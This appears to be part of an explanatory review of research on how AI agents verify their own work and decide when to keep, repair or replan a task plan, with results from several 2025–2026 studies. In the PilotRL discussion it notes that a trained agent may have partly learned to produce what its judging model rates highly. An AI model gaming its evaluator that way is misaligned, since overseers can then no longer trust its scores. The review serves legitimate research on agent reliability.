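An independent critic does better if it hasn't taken on the agent's view of the task. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a critic that saw the task requirements and the changes raised the score by 21.2 points, compared with 13.2 for one that saw the record of the run. When the critics also had to inspect the result visually, the gap shrank to 2.2 points (23.8 against 21.6). Review and revision added at most 25% to the cost on two sets of tasks, while having the agent recheck its own work brought little improvement for its cost. In the examples, the critic tried a case the agent had overlooked and gave the agent a failing test. That may explain why these critics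 helped when the reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* didn't.

Not all the evidence favours fresh readers. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison between reviews in a fresh session and in the original one was inconclusive. A fresh reader also doesn't know why the agent made its choices and may want to reopen good ones. One compromise is to show the reader the task, the current files and the test results first, and the decision log only after the reader has listed its objections.

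Testing an assumption helps only if the result would be different if the assumption were false. A load time of 90 milliseconds doesn't confirm that a cache works, for example, because the agent would see the same figure whether or not refunds changed the totals. Agents often get this wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes long runs in which agents treat later outputs as confirmation of an early assumption and never check it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), the agent repeatedly estimates the state of its surroundings, verifies the estimate and updates it, which improved results in several simulated environments.

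A scaffold can also check summaries for guesses. Min and Chen's version deletes every entry for which a judging model finds no source, and it raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs by 2.1–8.9%. The check has to run at every compaction, because most unsupported decisions and to-dos are new each time (only 20.5% reappeared in the next summary). Deleting an unsupported entry can also remove a sensible plan, so a scaffold could instead keep the entry and label it as a guess.

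Scheduled reviews help catch mistakes that cause no visible trouble. Mistakes tend to enter early, so the first review should come before much work depends on the plan. Another good time is just before compaction, while the full history is still available. The reviewer in the Pokémon project ran on a strict schedule and still failed, so scheduled reviews also need a reader with a separate view.

Once a check finds a mistake, someone has to correct every copy of it. Erasing the false belief was enough for the agent that threw its blocks, because the error existed only in its notes. An agent that has already built something on a false belief also needs a record of the error. Pakhomov and colleagues found that a rewritten history did worse than a note that acknowledged the error. For the cache, this means adding refunds to the plan, the summary and the conditions for reopening the step, and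 marking the old log entry as false. The monthly email also needs checking, since it may already have gone out with the wrong totals.

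## When should an agent keep, repair or replace its plan?

An agent that discovers the problem with refunds can keep its plan and accept that the report will sometimes be wrong, repair the plan by adding a step that clears the cache after each refund, or discard the plan and write a new one. An agent that keeps its plans too often risks lock-in, while one that replaces them too often wastes finished work. Before choosing, the agent has to decide whether to stop and examine the plan at all.

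### Bold and cautious agents

An agent, like Bratman and colleagues' repair robot, can be bold and keep to its plan, or cautious and stop to reconsider it. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, cites a 1991 paper by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff that compares the two policies in changing environments. The better policy depends on how fast the environment changes. A cautious agent in a stable environment spends time on checks that rarely lead it to change its plan, but if the environment changes quickly, a bold agent keeps finishing plans that no longer make sense.

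For a programming agent, the world may barely change during a task. Nobody else edited the sales program while the agent added and removed its cache, but the agent's knowledge changed when a test failed and again when it thought of refunds. A task in which the agent keeps learning things its plan didn't allow for, such as work on unfamiliar code, is therefore the equivalent of a fast-changing world.

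Paglieri and colleagues call a plan's gradual loss of usefulness "plan drift". They say it depends on the pace of change, the plan's level of detail and the accuracy of the model that wrote it. In chess, a plan to control the centre of the board lasts longer than a list of exact moves, but it gives less guidance about the next move.

### How often to replan

Paglieri and colleagues compare what an agent gains from a new plan with what the plan costs. If *V*(*c*, *p*) is the reward the agent can expect in context *c* with plan *p*, replanning is worthwhile when

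E[*V*(*c*, *p*_new)] − *V*(*c*, *p*_old) > *C*_tokens + *C*_delay + *C*_instability

The instability cost grows with how often the agent replans (*f*) and shrinks as the average quality of its plans (*Q*) improves:

*C*_instability = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

where *k* is a constant. According to this formula, an agent that writes perfect plans could replan at every step without any loss of stability.

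They tested different planning schedules in two games that they presented to the model as text. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. In the other game, the player looks for a target in a network of connected points but sees only the part near its current position, so it sometimes reaches a dead end. Llama-3.3-70B played each game 100 times per schedule, with no special training. These are three of the results for Crafter:

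| Schedule | Reward | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Never plan | 0.343 | 560 |
| Plan every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Plan at every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps gave the highest reward, but it used about 20 times as many tokens as never planning and improved the reward by only 0.036. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and lost most of that improvement.

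An intermediate schedule also did best in the network game, where the researchers counted a backtrack each time the player returned to the point it had occupied two steps earlier. Agents that planned at every step backtracked the most, and agents that never planned also backtracked a lot. Those that planned at moderate intervals backtracked less and reached the target more often. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that an agent that plans too often keeps changing its mind, and they suggest that the longer context may also have distracted the model from important information. The backtrack counts are fairly direct evidence that replanning can make an agent undo its own moves, although they also include sensible returns from dead ends.

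The best planning schedule varied with the model. In the network game, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse the more it planned, and best with no plan or a single plan at the start. The researchers suspect the game was too easy for it to need planning. In Crafter, planning at every step badly hurt the same model's performance, partly because it confused the plan tag with similar tags it had learned in training. Formatting errors, rather than indecision, may therefore explain some of the apparent harm from frequent planning.

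Since no single schedule suits every model and task, an agent would ideally decide for itself when to plan. When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either every time or never. Training the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B worked better. The researchers first trained it on 1,024 recorded games in which a larger model had planned every two to 12 steps, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well in the game. The trained model reached a reward of 0.387 with about 1,700 tokens, compared with 0.298 for a model that went through the same two stages without plans.

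The planning agent needed training on the recorded games. With reinforcement learning alone, it scored 0.210, while the agent without plans scored 0.274. Even after both stages of training, the planning agent often changed plans. GPT-5 mini judged that the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as a new threat. The remaining 39% took longer or ended without a good reason.

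### Agents that update their plan at every step

In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents to update their plan after every action. A single model both plans and acts. After step *t*, it leaves the plan's entries up to *t* unchanged and rewrites the later ones based on what it has just observed. Lu and colleagues tested the agents on six sets of tasks, including household chores, word puzzles and mazes. The scores reflect both whether an agent finished a task and how directly it did so.

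| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Uses a plan | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning before each action | No | 41.7 |
| Imitation of example runs | Yes | 63.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No | 63.3 |
| PilotRL | Yes | 70.4 |

An agent can therefore update its plan at every step and still get good results. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update schedule, because PilotRL was also trained differently from the other methods. The scores are also less reliable because DeepSeek-V3 both assigned rewards during training and judged the final tests, so the agent may have partly learned to produce what that model rates highly.

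Several differences could explain why constant planning hurt Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter but not these agents. PilotRL trains the model to follow plans, then to write better ones, and finally to do both together. In the second stage, it scores each plan for correctness and for how easily the executor can follow it. In Paglieri and colleagues' formula, this training raises *Q*, which makes frequent replanning less harmful. PilotRL also gives a lower reward to runs that finish the task by a roundabout route, which directly discourages the wavering that frequent planning can cause.

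Planning at every step also means something different in the two studies. In the Crafter tests, the agent was prompted to write a new high-level plan each time. PilotRL revises the unfinished part of an existing plan, which is closer to repair. An agent could revise its plan after every action and still change very little, so the number of updates is a poor measure of how committed it is. The tasks differ as well, since an agent in a maze learns something useful at almost every step but may learn nothing useful during a long stretch of routine work.

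### Replanning after a surprise

An agent could also follow its plan until something happens that it did not expect under that plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built for a cooking game in which two players prepare meals together. If both players wash dishes, nobody cooks, so each has to notice when the other switches tasks.

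The agent keeps a probability for each task its partner might be doing and updates these probabilities as it watches. If *b*(*s*) is the probability of task *s* before the latest actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ, then

*b*_new(*s*) ∝ *b*(*s*) × P(*a*₁ | *s*) × … × P(*a*ₘ | *s*)

The agent replans when its partner's recent actions would be very unlikely if the partner were still doing the task the agent had inferred. It checks this before updating its estimate of the partner's task, because the new estimate would fit those actions and they would no longer look unlikely. A partner may step aside for a moment without changing tasks, so the agent interrupts its own task only if it was confident in its estimate, the estimate had stayed the same for a while, and it hasn't just replanned.

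Goel and colleagues compared this rule with three others in nine combinations of kitchen and partner type. Each result is the average of five runs with each of four partners. The table shows the reward and the number of replans per game in four of these combinations.

| Kitchen and partners' preference | Surprise | Every ten steps | Partner finishes a task or picks up a key item | Second model decides |
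|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 / 2.0 | 1,490 / 43.0 | 1,510 / 169.0 | 1,480 / 119.0 |
| Open, chopping and cooking | 337 / 1.8 | 515 / 15.0 | 304 / 50.4 | 403 / 34.0 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 / 1.6 | 695 / 66.9 | 629 / 107.1 | 721 / 97.1 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 / 9.3 | 416 / 52.8 | 455 / 110.9 | 558 / 103.3 |

The surprise rule led to the fewest replans in all nine settings but earned the highest reward in only three. Rewards varied widely between runs (the standard deviation in the first setting was 410), so most of the differences could be due to chance. The experiment shows that an agent can replan far less often and do about as well, but not that replanning less improves the result, as it seemed to in the network game.

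Being able to interrupt a task seemed to matter. When the researchers gave the model the same estimates but didn't let it stop midway, the reward in the first setting fell from 1,533 to 1,190. An earlier agent, ProAgent, identified the partner's task just as accurately. But even when its estimate was correct, it chose or continued an unsuitable task 41% of the time in the open kitchen, compared with 20% for the new agent. Agents trained specifically for such games still earned more in most settings, which Goel and colleagues attribute mainly to weak planning by the language model.

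A programming agent could use a similar rule by writing down what it expects before each action. Suppose it adds the cache and expects all tests to pass. The failing test is a surprise, so the agent should reconsider the plan. When it removes the cache, it should expect the load time to return to 480 milliseconds, so that measurement is no surprise and gives it no reason to add the same cache again. The rule would allow the agent to remove the cache for good reason while discouraging it from needlessly adding it back, as a closure rule's conditions for reopening a step are meant to do.

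The method is harder to apply to programming than to the game. Goel and colleagues gave their agent a short, fixed list of tasks and a way to calculate how likely each action was under each task. A programming agent would have to state its own expectations, and results would rarely be surprising if those expectations were as vague as "this should help". The rule also doesn't detect a mistake that produces the expected result, such as the cache that ignored refunds.

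### Replanning after a failure

A failed step is a simpler signal to reconsider the plan. Aghzal, Stein and Yao studied this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), using 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop. The agent writes a list of subgoals and then works through them by clicking and typing. After each subgoal, a model checks whether the agent achieved it. If repeated attempts fail, the agent decides whether it can save the plan, then either continues from the last subgoal it completed or writes a new plan.

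The researchers allowed one round of replanning and report that it substantially increased the shares of subgoals and tasks completed. By then the agent had explored the site, so the new plan could use information the original lacked. That may explain why replanning helped here. In Crafter, by contrast, the agent often replanned when it had learned little since its last plan.

The revised plans looked less like the plans humans had written for the same tasks. When the agent wrote in ordinary language, its plans contained a clear match for 60.6% of the human steps before replanning and 56.1% after. When it used a formal planning language, the figure fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. The revised plans were not necessarily worse, because a plan that starts halfway through a task can leave out steps the agent has already finished,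 and a human who had hit the same obstacle might also have changed course.

Aghzal and colleagues found that carrying out the steps was a bigger problem than choosing them. If an agent can't find the right button, a new plan will help only if it doesn't require that button. A new plan also won't help if it is based on the same false belief that caused the failure, as happened in many of the runs Wang and colleagues studied.

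### A model of when to repair and when to replan

These experiments test when to reconsider a plan, but not how much of it to change. Tewari proposes a mathematical answer to that question in a theoretical paper dated November 2026. He works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect. The paper reports 1.6 million numerical checks of its basic model, but these test whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, not whether real agents behave this way.

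Suppose a plan has *n* actions left and one becomes impossible. Every action that depends on it, directly or through other actions, may now be invalid too. If *m* actions are affected, including the impossible one, the model defines the depth of the damage as *d* = *m*/*n*. This is a worst case, because some of the dependent actions may still be possible. For example, if a traveller's flight is cancelled but another one arrives at the same time, the rest of the trip can go ahead as planned.

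The agent can repair the plan, write a new one or abandon the goal, for instance by handing the task to a person. The model gives each option a value:

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Repair | *V* − quality loss − repair cost − σ × distance |
| Replan | *V* − replanning cost − σ × distance |
| Abandon | *W* |

*V* is the value of the best plan still available. The quality loss is how much worse a repaired plan is than that best plan. Both the quality loss and the effort of repair grow with the depth of the damage. The distance between the revised plan and the old one is the number of actions added or removed. The change penalty, σ, is the burden that each unit of distance puts on other people and agents. For example, a user may have to approve the plan again, or another agent may have to redo work that relied on it.

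Take a plan with ten actions and a value of 100. Replanning costs 8 and changes the plan by 0.6 per action, which makes a distance of 6. Repair costs 10*d*, loses 20*d* in quality, and changes the plan by 0.6*d* per action, or 6*d* in total. If the price on change is 1, then

repair = 100 − 20*d* − 10*d* − 6*d* = 100 − 36*d*

replan = 100 − 8 − 6 = 86

Repair and replanning have equal value when 36*d* = 14, or *d* ≈ 0.39. The agent should repair the plan if the damage is shallower than that and replan if it is deeper. If nobody else relies on the plan and the penalty is 0, repair is worth 100 − 30*d* and replanning is worth 92, so the threshold falls to *d* ≈ 0.27.

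Suppose the third action fails. The failure affects actions 3 to 10 if the ten actions form a single chain, with each depending on the one before, but only three actions in one chain if they form two separate chains of five.

| Plan | Actions affected | Price on change 1 | Price on change 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of ten | 8 (*d* = 0.8) | Replan (86 against 71.2) | Replan (92 against 76) |
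| Two chains of five | 3 (*d* = 0.3) | Repair (89.2 against 86) | Replan (92 against 91) |

The same broken action leads to different choices depending on how the plan's steps are connected. The penalty for changing the plan affects the choice only in the case with two chains, where repair and replanning have similar values. In that case, any penalty above about 0.24 makes repair the better choice.

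A third option is to abandon the goal, here by handing the task to a person. Suppose the penalty on change is 1 and handing over the task is worth 88. A new plan is worth only 86, so the agent should never replan. It should still repair the plan with two chains, but hand over the task with one.

If each action is equally likely to break, the average number affected is

1 + *R*/*n*

where *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or indirectly. For one chain of ten, *R* is 45 and the average is 5.5 actions. For two chains of five, *R* is 20 and the average is 3. A plan made of independent parts is therefore easier to repair. This gives a developer a way to reduce the need for replanning before anything goes wrong, though not every task can be split up like this.

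The thresholds depend heavily on numbers that an agent would have to guess. In the example, the first threshold would rise from 0.39 to 0.54 if the quality loss were 10*d* instead of 20*d*, and fall to 0.25 if it were 40*d*. Tewari suggests measuring the loss by occasionally both repairing and replanning after the same disruption and comparing the results. The developer would have to choose the penalty for changing the plan. The formula is probably more useful as a list of things to consider than as a calculation for an agent to run at each step.

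### When a flawed plan is worth keeping

A plan can also get worse without breaking. A second version of Tewari's model covers this case by adding the option to continue. It implies that an agent should often keep a plan it would not choose if starting over, because every revision carries a penalty.

In the simplest case, the agent has two periods left. Revising the plan costs κ, continuing with the flaw costs θ per period, and there is a probability *p* that a new disruption will damage the plan again before the second period. The agent should continue as long as

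θ ≤ κ / (2 − *p*)

An agent should tolerate larger flaws in its plan when a new disruption is more likely, because a repair is worth less if something else will soon go wrong. If a revision causes a loss of 6, the agent should tolerate a flaw that causes a loss of up to 3 per period when no new disruption can occur, up to 4 when there is a 50% chance of one, and up to 6 when one is certain.

Faster change complicates the comparison between bold and cautious agents. It makes checking a plan more useful but can make each repair less worthwhile. An agent in a fast-changing world might check its plan often and still revise it only for serious problems. Tewari proves the effect on repairs only for two periods. In simulations with no fixed end, more frequent disruptions made the agent more tolerant of problems in its plan in 22 of 25 cases.

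The second version also assumes that every repair makes the plan a little more awkward to work with, an effect Tewari calls "patch debt". Once this debt outweighs the savings from repair, the agent should write a new plan. The cache could reach this point if the agent wrote separate code to clear it after sales, then after refunds, then after corrections to old entries. Replacing these fixes with one rule that clears the cache whenever any record changes would probably be better than adding a fourth. But that rule would also be a kind of repair, and it would reduce the debt, which Tewari acknowledges breaks the model's assumption.

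The agent may not know how far the damage extends, and finding out takes time. According to the model, checking is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. In the ten-action example with a price of 1, suppose the depth is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. Without a check, repairing is worth 85.6 on average and replanning is worth 86. If the agent checks first, it can repair in the shallow case (92.8) and replan in the deep one (86), for an average of 89.4, so the check is worth up to 3.4. If the depth could only be 0.5 or 0.9, the agent would replan either way and should skip the check.

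### How well the model fits the evidence

The idea that changing a plan is itself a drawback comes from earlier work on automated planning. Tewari reports that Maria Fox, Alfonso Gerevini, Derek Long and Ivan Serina introduced the term "plan stability" in 2006 for how close a new plan stays to the old one. They argued that stable plans help the people and agents who rely on them. In one set of tests, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0%. Repair's advantage was greater on larger problems.

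The first result supports the model's assumption that repair changes less than replanning does. The second fits one of its predictions, because the computation needed for replanning should grow with the size of the whole problem, while repair should depend only on the size of the damaged part. But Tewari also cites a proof by Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler that, in the worst case, adapting an old plan takes as much computation as starting again, and that trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can take more.

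*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to revise a travel plan after a cancelled flight, an unavailable hotel or a closed attraction. Full replanning uses a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a solver to find a new itinerary. A repair program, which uses no language model, replaces the part of the plan that contains the failure and widens the repair if that doesn't work. In the third method, a language model edits the existing itinerary directly.

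The researchers used 500 cases with one disruption. In 125 of these, there was no solution, and the system had to recognise this. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all had solutions. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. "Kept" is the average share of the original itinerary that remained after a successful revision.

| Method | One disruption: success, kept | Several disruptions: success, kept | Average tokens: one, several |
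|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0%, 65% | 93.0%, 57% | 1,369, 1,594 |
| Repair program | 96.8%, 93% | 89.0%, 87% | 0, 0 |
| Direct editing | 87.8%, 93% | 67.0%, 86% | 23,469, 67,631 |

With one disruption, replanning and the repair program succeeded about equally often, but the repair program kept much more of the original trip. With several disruptions, replanning did slightly better. Tewari sees this as the switch from repair to replanning that the model predicts when damage is more severe.

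The evidence for such a switch is weak. Replanning solved eight more of the 200 cases than the repair program did, but the repair program ran out of time in 12, so a longer time limit might have closed the gap. With the other two language models, replanning succeeded in 85.5% and 84.0% of these cases, less often than the repair program did. The cases with several disruptions used different itineraries, which Yuan and colleagues didn't match for difficulty. They didn't measure the depth of damage or the quality of the revised trips. Tewari placed the results on a chart of the model by judgement, without fitting any numbers to them.

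Small repairs can take more computation than full replanning. In one comparison, direct editing after a single disruption usually changed one item but used about 17 times as many tokens as replanning. Tewari acknowledges that repair by a language model may take roughly the same amount of computation however little it changes. If so, keeping the plan stable is a stronger reason to repair shallow damage than saving computation.

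The replanning method also didn't favor the original bookings, because the solver looked for any itinerary that met the requirements. A solver could instead search all valid itineraries for the one with the fewest changes, which Yuan and colleagues describe as an ideal but didn't test. The model leaves out this option, which may be the best, because it compares only a repair that changes little with a new plan that changes a lot. A developer could try the same thing with a language model by giving it the old plan and asking it to justify every change.

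An agent also needs to recognise when neither repair nor replanning will work. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the replanning system gave up on only 85 of the 125 trips that had no solution, while direct editing with the same model gave up on all 125.

### If new plans cost nothing

Language models keep reducing the work of writing a plan. Tewari argues that once a new plan takes no effort to write, an agent's only reason to keep its old one is that others rely on it. In the ten-action example, setting the replanning cost to zero and the price on change to 1 lowers the threshold for replanning to about 0.17. If the price on change is also zero, a new plan is worth 100 and a repaired one 100 − 30*d*, so the agent should replan after even the smallest disruption.

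This conclusion depends on the assumption that a new plan is always the best one available. A language model's plans vary in quality, and some fail. Tewari's appendix adds a probability *q* that a new plan works, with the agent abandoning the goal if it doesn't. If replanning is free and nobody else relies on the plan, a new plan is then worth

*q* × *V* + (1 − *q*) × *W*

which is less than *V* whenever the plan might fail and abandoning the goal is worth less than achieving it. Suppose new plans work 90% of the time and abandonment is worth 50. A new plan is then worth 95, while a repair that is sure to work is worth 100 − 30*d*. The agent should repair whenever the depth is below about 0.17. This is the same threshold as before, but here it comes entirely from the risk of a bad plan.

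Repairs can fail too, but that hardly changes the result. If one action in ten is damaged and the repair also has a 90% chance of working, repair is worth 96.7, because the agent can still fall back on a free new plan. So in Tewari's own extended model, the claim that only others' reliance justifies keeping a plan is false when new plans are unreliable, and nearly true when they are very reliable. If new plans worked 99% of the time, a new plan would be worth 99.5, more than the 97 from repairing one action in ten, even with a repair that was certain to work.

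The strongest reply is that if plans take no effort to write, an agent could write another when the first one fails. Two independent attempts, each with a 90% chance of success, give a 99% chance that at least one works. But the agent must recognise a bad plan before acting on it, and the attempts must fail independently. In Mehta's repeated runs on software bugs, the failures were often not independent.

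An old plan can also preserve lessons that compaction has removed from the context. A new plan written without them might reintroduce the cache that is never cleared. Writing that plan could take almost no time, but carrying it out would take another 12 minutes.

Replacing a plan is less risky when the agent can easily test the new one first. For the sales report, the agent could try several designs in separate copies of the program and run every test on each before changing the real one. If the tests cover refunds as well as sales, it can replace its plan with little risk. An agent booking travel can't test a replacement flight this way, and once it cancels the old booking, the seat may be gone.
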